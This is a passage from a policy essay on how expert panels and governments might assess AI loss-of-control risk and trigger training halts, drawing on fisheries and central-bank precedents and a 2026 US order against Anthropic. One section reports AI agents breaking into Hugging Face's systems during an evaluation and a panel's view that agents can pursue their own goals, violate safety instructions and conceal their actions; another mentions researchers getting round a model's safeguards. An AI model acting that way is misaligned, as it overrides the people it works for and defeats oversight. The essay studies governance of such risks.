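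They also criticise how the preliminary report handles disagreement. It notes only that "no member endorses every point", so readers cannot tell whether one expert or nineteen doubted a given claim. This is a modest fault in a general survey, but it would be a serious one in a finding that might lead to a halt, because a government whose threshold is 2 per cent needs to know whether the dissenters put the risk at 1 per cent or at 10.

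Tucker and colleagues also point out that the panel criticises developers for assessing their own systems but then relies heavily on developers' evidence. This reliance is hard to avoid because, as Ressa said at the launch, only developers can see how their systems behave in the real world, and everyone else gets what they choose to share. The panel could label this evidence more clearly, but it would need access to the systems to get better evidence.

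The panel does not appear to have replied to the article directly, but the UN's FAQ answers part of it. According to the FAQ, members must disclose interests that could create a conflict, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The last point addresses the fear of line-by-line approval like the IPCC's, but the FAQ does not meet the demand that the panel publish the disclosures and explain how it settles disagreements. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the critics are not hostile to the idea of one.

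| Independence in | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The chair has the final word; nominees can add footnotes | The forty members decide; no government or UN approval |
| Appointments | Britain chose the chair, who chooses the writers; governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General proposes members and the General Assembly appoints them; members elect the co-chairs |
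| Money and staff | Britain provides the secretariat, with help from Mila | Three governments and a private fund donate; UN offices supply staff |

### The brief on the Hugging Face incident

The panel came closest to a finding about particular AI systems in its first thematic brief, on 21 September. During an evaluation at OpenAI in the summer, AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel concluded that three conditions for a loss of control had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) adds that the panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but also does not treat that uncertainty as evidence that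 such systems will stay controllable.

The panel published an unedited version of the brief while world leaders were gathering in New York. A text that needed every government's approval would probably not have been ready by then. The drawback of this speed, as Oweke notes, is that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as mainly a failure of the model. They also ask why the panel picked this incident, and again complain that its structure is opaque. The panel acknowledged that the immediate lesson was about neglected cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they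 do.

The incident supports both readings. A fine and better barriers might be enough if poor security was the main cause, but the case for stopping training is stronger if the training was. A panel that makes no recommendations can therefore still push governments towards one remedy by stressing one cause over the other.

### Proposals that give governments a part

Both bodies can report faster and more candidly because governments don't control the text, but no government has to accept their findings or explain why it ignores them. Before the UN panel existed, two groups of researchers looked for ways to combine independent science with more political support.

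*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, by Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, says that the British-led report accomplished a great deal in a short time, but with a narrow scope and a limited set of stakeholders. It proposes running two assessments side by side: a broad UN-led process involving member states, and an independent annual report on the risks of advanced AI. Today's arrangement looks similar, except that the UN panel is also independent of member states. Governments therefore have two expert surveys but have not themselves agreed to any assessment of AI risk.

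*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), written at Oxford while governments were still negotiating the UN resolution, proposed combining both elements in one body. A committee of 15 to 20 experts without direct ties to industry or government would write an annual report, and a council of forty member states would review it. Any state on the council could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the experts' text would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes if all forty took part. The United States and China therefore could not change the text without support from other states.

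The council would also have to approve the whole report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by two thirds, so fourteen states could block approval. Morse and colleagues make the experts' text the default for adoption, but they do not say whether it would stand if the vote failed. Twenty-seven states without large AI industries could also amend a warning to make it stronger than the experts thought justified, and readers would need to see the original draft to notice.

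For an annual survey this seems a reasonable compromise, since objecting governments would have to identify themselves in the footnotes and most could not claim they hadn't been consulted. The General Assembly chose a different arrangement for the UN panel, in which no council of states reviews the reports.

### If either body had to rule on a model

At the July launch, a journalist asked why the UN panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio answered that making recommendations was not the panel's role. In June, the US Department of Commerce had ordered Anthropic to disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide, and Anthropic had restored them the night before the launch, after 18 days. The order applied to finished models and did not halt training, but neither the panel nor the Safety Report's writers have the power to stop either.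 Tucker and colleagues point out that officials imposed and reversed the order at their own discretion.

Some governments want a stronger link between assessment and action. In September, 22 countries called for exploring an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The states would still have to decide what to do once convened. Even that may go too far for Trump, who said at the General Assembly the same month that he opposed global control of AI, as the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* reports.

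Suppose the forty members of the imaginary conditional treaty asked the UN panel whether a new model had raised the risk of losing control above their 1 per cent threshold. The panel's job is to synthesise existing research, and there may be none on a model that is still in training. The panel would need test results from the developer or an AI safety institute, and rules for keeping them confidential. If an army was training the model, the panel could not consider it without a new mandate. The Safety Report would lack the same evidence, because its rules also limit it to surveying the literature.

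The panel would also have to give a yes or no answer, whereas a report can describe disagreement. Suppose 24 of the 40 members think the risk is above the threshold and 16 think it is below. The answer would be yes under a simple majority rule, but no if the rule required two thirds of all members, which takes 27 votes. Now suppose the four members who work for technology companies are all among the 16 and have to step aside because of a conflict of interest. The 24 are then exactly two thirds of the remaining 36, so the answer is yes again, and the recusal rule has decided whether the training must stop. For the Safety Report, the existing rules would give the decision to Bengio alone, which is tolerable for the wording of a survey but hard to defend for a finding that could close down a company's main project.

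The panel's schedule would have to change as well. Its next annual report is due for the dialogue in May 2027, and its members have other jobs and meet mostly online. A developer could begin and finish a training run between two reports. Someone would have to be on call, with enough staff to analyse new tests within days or weeks.

Governments would probably also become less willing to leave the UN panel independent. Rich countries defended its freedom from governments when its reports could not stop any of their companies. If its findings could lead to a halt, they would have reason to seek influence by other means, most obviously through appointments and funding. All forty members' terms end on 11 February 2029, so the General Assembly could replace the whole panel at once after an unwelcome finding. Longer terms that end in different years, and a budget that no single donor can cut, would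 make the panel harder to influence.

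## Experts assess and governments decide

Neither the Safety Report nor the UN panel can make a government act. Under an advisory design, governments would still be free not to act even if experts found that the risk of losing control of AI had crossed a treaty's threshold.

The argument for leaving ministers free to decide starts from the harm a halt would do to people who never asked for it. Somebody should answer for that harm, and voters can dismiss a minister but not a panel of scientists. Ministers also know things about armies, economies and foreign governments that AI testers do not. A halt also needs inspectors, police and courts to enforce it, and they take orders from their own government. Each point is plausible, but some of them justify giving ministers only partial freedom.

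### Costs that somebody must answer for

A year-long halt might delay new medicines, shrink pension funds that hold AI companies' shares and leave builders at half-finished data centres without work. But continued training also imposes a danger on people who did not choose it. In the earlier example, Government A expects to lose more by continuing at a 3 per cent risk than by halting, so if its ministers do nothing, its citizens bear the larger expected loss. Someone should therefore be accountable for the decision to wait as well as for the decision to halt.

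Elections hold politicians only weakly accountable for prevention. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US election results with federal disaster spending in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). They found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparation, even though each dollar spent on preparation saved an estimated $15 in later damage. A successful halt would have the same problem, because voters would feel its downsides and never see the catastrophe it prevented. A minister seeking re-election therefore has a reason to wait for better data, even when waiting carries a larger expected loss than acting.

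Accountability is also weaker in an international council. If forty ministers vote on a halt, French voters can punish the French minister but not the other thirty-nine, and each minister can blame the rest. Some member states would not hold competitive elections at all. The democratic argument for leaving the decision to ministers is therefore stronger for a national halt than for one under a treaty, although a scientific panel would still be no more accountable than ministers. Elected governments can also delegate a high-stakes decision and still answer for having done so, as they do when they let a central bank set interest rates.

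### What ministers know

Governments may know facts that can change the right decision without changing the panel's estimate. An intelligence service may know that a foreign army is secretly training a model as capable as the ones under discussion. A finance ministry may know which banks would fail if AI companies' shares collapsed, and diplomats may know whether Beijing or Washington intends to comply. Secret training abroad would raise Government A's threshold, because a halt would then remove less of the risk, and a panel that knew only the test results would miss this.

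This is a good reason for ministers to share what they know, but they could do that without having the final say. They could brief panel members who hold security clearances, or publish their own estimate of how well a halt would work. Outsiders cannot check secret information, so a minister can also use it to justify a decision made for other reasons. The people with the best military information often have a stake in the answer, since a defence ministry that relies on frontier models would be judging whether to stop making them.

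### Who carries out the order

The argument that governments should decide because they must enforce the halt is harder to rebut. An expert panel has no inspectors, and there is no world police force to close a data centre for it. If a government thought the panel's finding was wrong, it could send its inspectors late, interpret the order narrowly or leave the treaty. A government that had activated the halt itself would have less reason to do any of these.

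But governments can agree to obey an order before they know what it will be. They do so whenever they sign a treaty that lets a court rule against them, and most of them obey most such rulings. The enforcement argument therefore shows that governments must have agreed to the arrangement, but they could have done so years before the finding. Nobody has tested whether a government would keep to its agreement after a finding against its own leading company.

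The developer's agreement seems to matter less. In June 2026, Anthropic obeyed a US government order within about five hours, though it publicly called the order a mistake. Officials had threatened penalties that no scientific panel could impose.

### Catch limits in the European Union

Decades of European fishing policy show how ministers treat non-binding scientific advice. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, a government-funded scientific body, publishes a recommended maximum catch for each fish stock. The European Commission proposes limits, and ministers from the member states set them, usually at a December meeting. The ministers may set limits above the recommended catch, whereas American fishery managers may not exceed the limit their scientists recommend.

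Ministers have set fishing limits above the scientific advice more often than not. *Fisheries mismanagement* (2011), by Bethan O'Leary and colleagues, found that they did so in 68 per cent of decisions from 1987 to 2011. *Landing the blame* (2016), by Griffin Carpenter and colleagues, found that about seven in ten limits from 2001 to 2015 were above the advice, with an average excess of about 20 per cent. Denmark and Britain gained the most extra tonnage, and Spain and Portugal the most in percentage terms.

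The New Economics Foundation, the think tank where Carpenter worked, put the size of the excess at 42 per cent in 2001 and 8 per cent in 2018. The share of limits above the advice fell much less, so ministers were still frequently overruling the scientists, but by smaller amounts. A 2013 reform gave them a legal deadline of 2020 to bring fishing down to the largest catch a stock can sustain year after year, which they missed for some stocks. The reform probably helped, although the excess had begun to shrink before it.

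Setting a catch limit above the scientific advice was not always irresponsible. Different species often swim together and are caught in the same nets, so when scientists advise catching no cod, a strict limit can also close a healthy haddock fishery. Ministers are entitled to weigh cod against the livelihoods of haddock crews, because that is a choice about values. The areas that scientists assess also do not always match the areas for which ministers set limits, so any comparison between the advice and the limits is approximate.

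Still, the ministers had specific, public, numerical advice every year, and for decades they mostly set catch limits above it. A lower limit hurts a particular port this winter, while the benefit comes years later and goes partly to other countries' boats. An AI halt would likewise hurt identifiable companies at once and protect everybody, including the citizens of countries that had refused to take part. Fishing ministers can at least correct an overshoot by cutting the catch next year, but a government that continued training past the threshold might not get another chance to decide.

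### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The nearest real case in AI went the other way. A government intervened quickly, and it published no expert finding first.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Freifeld and Shepardson report that a person close to the company said the government had approved the release. The source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's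 Fable* (2026) claims only that officials knew of the plan and did not object.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around some of the safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all developers' frontier models.

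By Anthropic's account, the government called the company at 1 p.m. the next day and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Officials say they had already spent hours trying to persuade the company. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It now needed a licence before it could let any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, use either model anywhere in the world. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

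#### The evidence and the testers

Lutnick cited a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule about exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and then reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order.

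The two sides disagreed about how serious the weakness was. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, described it as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that several less capable models, including a competitor's, found the same software flaws when the company tested them. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

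They also disagreed about Anthropic's conduct. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, while a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything. Relations were already bad. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after a dispute over military uses, and officials suspected that a foreign telecoms company with access to an earlier Mythos model had ties to China. "They screwed us," an official complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). These grievances may explain the speed of the order, but they are not evidence about the model.

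The American AI safety institute, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the department that Lutnick runs, but its part in the decision is unclear. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a congressional hearing in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was CAISI's job. His remarks, as S&P Global (2026) reports them, don't establish whether CAISI had examined Amazon's report in the day or so it would have had before Lutnick signed. Kessler also confirmed that there had been no review by other departments and argued that the law did not require one.

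CAISI's involvement after the order is better documented. According to Anthropic, its researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that was also their opinion on 12 June, the government's own experts might have advised against the order. But this is Anthropic's summary of their view, and the company had an obvious interest in a favourable one. CAISI may also have been in a weak position to object. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report, dated the day Fable came out, that the White House had reined in the institute.

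#### The lawyers' objections

Lawyers disagreed about how far the law extended. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the legal authority for the order was plausible but the facts were unclear. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) still called the order a "standardless export letter" and wanted Congress to write standards and a process. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

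One problem was whether Anthropic had exported anything. Its users send questions over the internet and receive answers, while the model stays on the company's servers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that such remote access is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to control remote access as an export, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it. Another problem was that the rule did not match the order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it odd that Lutnick used a rule about military intelligence in a few named countries to restrict foreign nationals from every country.

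Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued but dropped the case once access returned, so no court ruled on the order. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes Legion's lawyer, who said the case was about whether an agency can act "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power. It argued that the process should be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order met none of those conditions. It also warned that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases, because nobody knows how to make a model's safeguards impossible to get around.

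#### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. In his letter, quoted in Reddie (2026), *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, he wrote that he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place". On 30 June he withdrew the order altogether, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. Lutnick referred to a new evaluation of the risks, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was not immediately clear why the government had changed its mind.

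Anthropic could keep training models under the order, so it was not a halt. But it is the closest a government has come to the decision ministers would face under an advisory design, and it shows that ministers can act too early or on weak evidence, as well as too late.

Acting on thin evidence can be reasonable when the danger is immediate and the government can reverse the order. An 18-day stop does little harm compared with a successful attack on a power grid. But the benefit of a stop depends on how much risk it removes. If attackers could get the same help from models that stayed online, as Anthropic claims, the order removed almost no risk, while customers lost access for two and a half weeks. Those customers included organisations that were using Mythos 5 to repair their own software. If officials were right that the weakness gave access to abilities no other model had, the order may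 have been worth the disruption. An expert finding could have addressed that question before the order or within days of it, but the public never saw one.

In an August letter, the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) raises both dangers. It argues that the government "cannot be passive" after July's Hugging Face break-in, and it criticizes the process and transparency of the June order.

### Findings, deadlines and reasons

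An advisory design could leave the decision with ministers and still make both kinds of error less likely. The simplest improvement is to publish the experts' finding before ministers decide. In June, CAISI's opinion reached the public through the company it was testing. In August, Khanna (2026) complained that CAISI had stopped publishing some of its results. If the institute had to publish its estimate, its range and any dissent, neither a minister nor a company could falsely claim its support. The experts would need to keep dangerous details, such as how to defeat a safeguard, confidential, but they could share them with a parliamentary committee with security clearance.

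Publishing scientific advice is not enough by itself to make governments follow it. Ministers set fishing quotas above the levels scientists advised for years, even though the advice was public the whole time.

Deadlines would keep ministers from putting off discussion of a finding indefinitely. A treaty could give them thirty days to announce a decision, even if they decide to do nothing. It could also let a minister act in an emergency before the experts have finished. Lutnick's order applied "until further notice", so he had no deadline for reviewing it. Under a better rule, the experts would report within, say, fourteen days of an emergency order, and the minister would then have to confirm or withdraw it. The experts would need enough staff and access to work that fast without being careless.

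A duty to give reasons is probably the most valuable of the three. Under Britain's Climate Change Act 2008, an independent committee recommends a limit on the country's emissions for each five-year period. A minister can set a different limit but must publish the reasons. The government must also answer the committee's progress reports by a fixed date each year.

A government should give separate reasons for each part of its decision on a halt, and a bare statement that the time was not right would not be enough. Suppose the panel reports a 3 per cent risk of loss of control and Government B lets training continue. Its ministers could accept the 3 per cent and explain that they consider a loss of control only twenty times as bad as a halt, which puts their threshold for a halt at 5 per cent. Voters could then dispute the figure of twenty. If the ministers rejected the 3 per cent instead,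 they would have to say what was wrong with the tests, and the panel could reply. If they thought a halt would fail because other countries would cheat, they could say so without revealing how they knew.

The same duty to give reasons would apply to a minister who intervenes without a finding or against one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggests that the Commerce Department should have explained in June the nature of the threat, the steps that would end the restriction, and whether other companies' models had the same weakness. The last item would have been especially useful because some people suspected that the government was singling out a company it disliked. Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives asked for much of this within a week, according to the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Bipartisan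 Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). They asked about the legal authority, the technical evaluation and the review process, which a duty to give reasons would have required the department to explain without being asked.

Reasons are easier to check against a written standard. Anthropic observes that governments have no agreed standard for when a weakness in a model's safeguards justifies action, and it is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a weakness by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A weakness that only reproduces what other models offer would score low on the first criterion. Governments would be unwise to adopt the companies' own scale unchanged, but a minister who had to apply some such scale in public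 would find it harder to act on a grudge or a phone call.

Ministers can still give bad or vague reasons, and courts usually defer to them on national security. European fishing ministers had to defend their quotas to the press every December, yet much of the bargaining stayed private, and in 2020 the European Ombudsman criticised them for not publishing the documents during the negotiations. A government determined to let its own company keep training could do so by publishing a page of reasons on the thirtieth day.

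## Experts decide and governments carry out

Under a delegated design, the experts' finding activates the halt, and governments must send in the inspectors. Ministers could still publish their reasons for waiting, but the halt would already have begun. A government would agree to this only if it did not trust itself, or its successor, to decide well when the time came. Economists have developed a theory of this distrust, mainly in work on inflation, and American fisheries have used a similar arrangement for about fifteen years.

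### Promises that stop being attractive

A plan is time-inconsistent if it includes a step that looks best in advance but not when the time comes to take it. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build houses there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams. Once the houses exist, however, protecting them is worth the cost. Builders expect this, so they build the houses, and the army's engineers then build the dams. The government made a sensible choice at every stage but still got the result it wanted to avoid, which a law against building there would have prevented.

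Their main example is inflation. They assume that unemployment falls below its natural rate only when prices rise faster than people expected:

unemployment = natural rate + λ × (expected inflation − actual inflation)

The constant λ (lambda) measures how strongly unemployment responds to surprise inflation. Suppose the natural rate of unemployment is 5 per cent and λ is 0.5. If people believe a promise of zero inflation, the government can produce 4 per cent inflation and cut unemployment to 3 per cent. But workers and firms see the temptation, expect 4 per cent inflation from the start and set wages to match. Unemployment then stays at 5 per cent, with inflation at 4 per cent. If the government now kept its promise, unemployment would rise to 7 per cent, so it doesn't. The country would have been better off if the government had been unable to break its promise. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules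 vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, so it does not require a greedy ruler or a conflict of interests.

Data centres could create the same problem as the houses. In the earlier example, a halt costs Government A 1 unit (C) and a loss of control would cost it 50 (L), so a halt is worthwhile when the risk exceeds C/L, or 2 per cent. If AI companies and their lenders expect the government to keep its promise, they will spread their investments and limit their debts. If they expect it to relent, they may build so much that a halt would cost 2.5, raising the threshold to 5 per cent. A government facing a risk of 3 per cent will then rationally let training continue, as the companies expected.

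Ministers may also have a cruder reason to break the promise, even if they were sincere when they signed the treaty. Let R be the political damage they feel only when they have to decide, such as angry donors, a falling stock market before an election or headlines about redundancies. When they sign, they compare p × L with C. When the finding arrives, they compare p × L with C + R, so their threshold becomes (C + R)/L. With R at 2, that is 3/50, or 6 per cent. A risk of 3 per cent means an expected loss of 1.5, which was enough to justify a halt when they weighed it against 1 but is not enough when they weigh it against 3.

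This mechanism differs from Kydland and Prescott's. In their model, policymakers take the whole future into account, and the problem comes from what other people expect them to do. Delegation helps with both problems. If the finding activates the halt, R plays no part in the decision, and training stops at the 2 per cent that governments chose when they signed. Companies that believe this will happen also have less reason to overbuild.

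The argument about R works only if R is a burden on ministers and not on the public. If the redundancies are worse than anyone foresaw, the extra loss belongs in C, and a higher threshold is correct. Ministers who want to escape a promise will naturally describe their own difficulties as new information about the national interest, and outsiders will often be unable to tell the two apart.

Kydland and Prescott argued for rules, which need not involve experts. One example is a ban on training above a fixed amount of compute. The case for adding an expert panel is that nobody can yet specify in advance which test results would mean that the risk has reached 2 per cent.

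### What delegation gives up

A government that cannot break its promise also cannot respond to surprises. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) considers a central banker who cares more about stable prices, relative to employment, than society does. Appointing her lowers inflation because nobody expects her to create surprise inflation. But after a large supply shock, such as a jump in oil prices, she lets employment swing more than society would want. Rogoff concludes that the ideal banker places a "large, but finite" weight on inflation.

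Suppose an epidemic breaks out while frontier models are doing much of the work on a vaccine, raising C from 1 to 3 and the right threshold from 2 to 6 per cent. If the risk is 3 per cent, a panel bound to the old threshold would order a halt that costs 3 to avoid an expected loss of 1.5. At the same risk in an ordinary year, ministers swayed by R would not order a halt, accepting an expected loss of 1.5 to avoid a cost of 1. Delegation therefore loses 1.5 in the emergency and gains 0.5 in the ordinary year, so it is worthwhile only if fewer than one finding in four coincides with an emergency. If the risk is 5.5 per cent, delegation loses only 0.25 in an emergency and gains 1.75 in an ordinary year, so it is worthwhile as long as fewer than seven findings in eight coincide with an emergency. A fixed threshold therefore does the most harm when the risk is just above it.

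Later economists looked for ways to keep the commitment without appointing an extreme banker. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* argues that society does better to give a central bank a well-chosen inflation target, at least if high unemployment in one period does not carry over into the next. For a treaty, this suggests governments should write down the threshold themselves and appoint experts with ordinary attitudes to risk rather than people who fear AI more than the public does.

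### The record of independent central banks

Governments have tested delegation most widely in monetary policy. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) compared sixteen industrialised countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower average inflation. Growth and unemployment were no worse and not noticeably more variable, so their data did not show the cost that Rogoff predicted.

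Such a comparison cannot show that independence caused the low inflation. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that in some countries a strong financial sector opposed to inflation produces both an independent central bank and stable prices. On that view, legal independence would achieve little in a country without such support. If the same is true of AI, a treaty would mainly bind the governments that already wanted to halt.

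Laws are also a poor guide to a central bank's actual independence. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) studied 72 countries and found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrialised countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, inflation was higher where the central bank's governor changed more often. A government that can replace the governor whenever it likes still controls interest rates, even if the law gives that power to the bank. More recently, Carola Binder found that about a tenth of central banks face political pressure, and that this pressure is associated with higher inflation.

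A central bank also carries out its own decisions. When it sets an interest rate, commercial banks respond within hours. A scientific panel would have to rely on a government's inspectors to stop a training run, so the evidence from central banks does not show whether governments would obey an order to act against their own companies.

### American catch limits

Fishing policy is a closer parallel, because US scientists set a ceiling that public authorities then have to enforce. Eight regional councils, made up largely of state officials and people from the fishing industry, manage the fish in federal waters. A 2006 reform of the Magnuson-Stevens Act, the main fisheries law, barred the councils from allowing more fishing than their scientists recommend. All federally managed fisheries had to have catch limits by the end of 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ending Overfishing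 and Rebuilding Fish Stocks in U.S. Federal Waters*.

NOAA Fisheries, the federal agency in charge, describes the steps in *Setting an Annual Catch Limit*. The first number is the overfishing limit, the catch that corresponds to the largest yield a stock can sustain in the long run. A scientific committee then recommends a lower figure to allow for scientific uncertainty. The council sets the annual catch limit, which may not exceed the committee's figure. If the overfishing limit is 10,000 tonnes and the committee recommends 8,500, the council can choose 8,500 or 7,000 but not 9,000. The council also decides on seasons, equipment and the size of fish that people may keep. It therefore makes most of the decisions that affect fishermen differently from one another, within a limit on the total catch that scientists set.

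Overfishing, which means catching fish too fast for the largest sustainable yield, has since become uncommon. The US government's 2018 report listed 30 of 317 stocks as subject to overfishing, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *U.S. Says Number of Overfished Fish Stocks at All-Time Low* (2018). NOAA Fisheries' *Status of Stocks 2024* lists 23 of the 372 stocks whose status was known at the end of 2024, or about 6 per cent. Fishermen stayed within the annual limit for about 91 per cent of stocks that year. European ministers may exceed the scientific advice, and have done so in most of their decisions since the 1980s.

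The binding rule is only one possible reason for this record. A study in *Science* examined two decades of data on 170 US stocks and concluded that the law does not constrain most fisheries. The Global Seafood Alliance's *Rhetoric about 'underfishing' in U.S. waters may be misguided* reports that fishermen leave so many fish uncaught mainly for economic reasons, which would make the limits easy to obey. The list of overfished stocks can also change when scientists revise their methods, and the overfishing status of 150 managed stocks is unknown.

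The best evidence that such rules can work comes from an older part of the same law. Since 1996, managers have had to reduce fishing once a stock falls below a threshold that scientists set in advance, often half the population that gives the largest sustainable yield. They must then rebuild the stock within ten years, with at least an even chance of success. They may take longer for biological reasons but not for economic ones. This rule resembles a conditional halt more closely than the annual catch limit does.

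Frank and Oremus (2025), in *Regulating Biological Resources*, compared American fish stocks that crossed the threshold with depleted European stocks, because the European Union had no comparable rule until 2013. The American stocks grew by 52 per cent relative to the European ones. Earlier studies had also recorded recoveries, but without a comparison group they could not rule out that the stocks would have recovered anyway. Frank and Oremus also found that American stocks that fell below the same thresholds before 1989, when managers were not obliged to act, kept declining. They found no sign that falling demand explained the recovery.

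The paper estimates that at least 69 per cent of the rebuilt stocks also earned more over time than they would have without the rule. That estimate covers only stocks that recovered, so it probably overstates the policy's financial benefit. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and it does not test the 2006 ceiling. Recoveries were also stronger where fishermen complied. In New England they often did not, even though the limits were binding and the country had a coast guard and courts.

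#### The summer of the red snapper

In 2017 the federal government itself allowed fishing that it expected to exceed a catch limit. Private anglers in the Gulf of Mexico had a three-day federal season for red snapper, which was still recovering from overfishing. The Department of Commerce reopened the season from 16 June until early September, every Friday to Sunday and on a few other days, according to the Federal Register's *Fisheries of the Caribbean, Gulf of Mexico, and South Atlantic* (2017). Earthjustice's *Court Closes Door On Repeat Of Illegal Gulf Red Snapper Season* reports that the department admitted that anglers would "substantially exceed" their catch limit and that the stock's recovery might take up to six years longer.

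Two conservation groups sued in July. FERN's *U.S. agrees not to extend Gulf snapper season in court order* reports that the department agreed not to repeat the extension in 2018. By the time a judge made that agreement a court order in December, the anglers had had 42 days of fishing instead of three. Earthjustice, whose lawyers represented one of the groups, reports in *Ocean Conservancy Sues the Trump Administration* that internal memos discussed how the decision might force Congress to dismantle conservation measures.

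The law did constrain the government, since it gave opponents grounds to sue and prevented a repeat the next year. A court that takes five months to rule can still protect next summer's fish, but it would be of little use against an AI developer that finished its training run in the third month.

### Pressure on the finding

Under a delegated design, a scientific finding activates a halt automatically, so anyone who wants to prevent the halt has to prevent the finding. A company with billions of dollars at stake would start by lobbying the scientists, whereas under an advisory design it would lobby ministers after the scientists had reported. Governments would also try to influence the scientists through appointments and budgets.

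A government can prevent a halt by replacing one expert, without changing a test result or telling any expert what to think. Suppose a panel of nine uses its median estimate, and its members put the risk at 0.5, 1, 1, 1.5, 2.5, 3, 3, 4 and 6 per cent. The median is 2.5 per cent, which is above a 2 per cent threshold for a halt. If the government replaces any one of the five members with the highest estimates with someone who estimates 0.5 per cent, the median falls to 1.5 per cent and training continues.

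American fisheries have the same weakness, because the councils appoint the members of the scientific committees whose recommendations bind them. Budget cuts can also undermine scientific limits, though more slowly. Ocean Conservancy's *Recent Trends Impacting U.S. Fisheries and American Seafood* (2025) describes a stock, overfished for decades, that went through nearly a month of unsustainable fishing because NOAA Fisheries did not issue the rules to close the fishery in time. The scientific limit was still in force. The group, which campaigns for ocean protection, links such failures to staff cuts and delayed contracts.

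This objection does not defeat delegation, because the pressure exists under every design and ministers are susceptible to it too. But it does make the rules for appointing and paying the experts at least as important as the threshold, so drafters should not leave them for later. Several institutions could each choose some of the members, and the panel could publish every member's estimate so that a sudden change after a new appointment would be visible.

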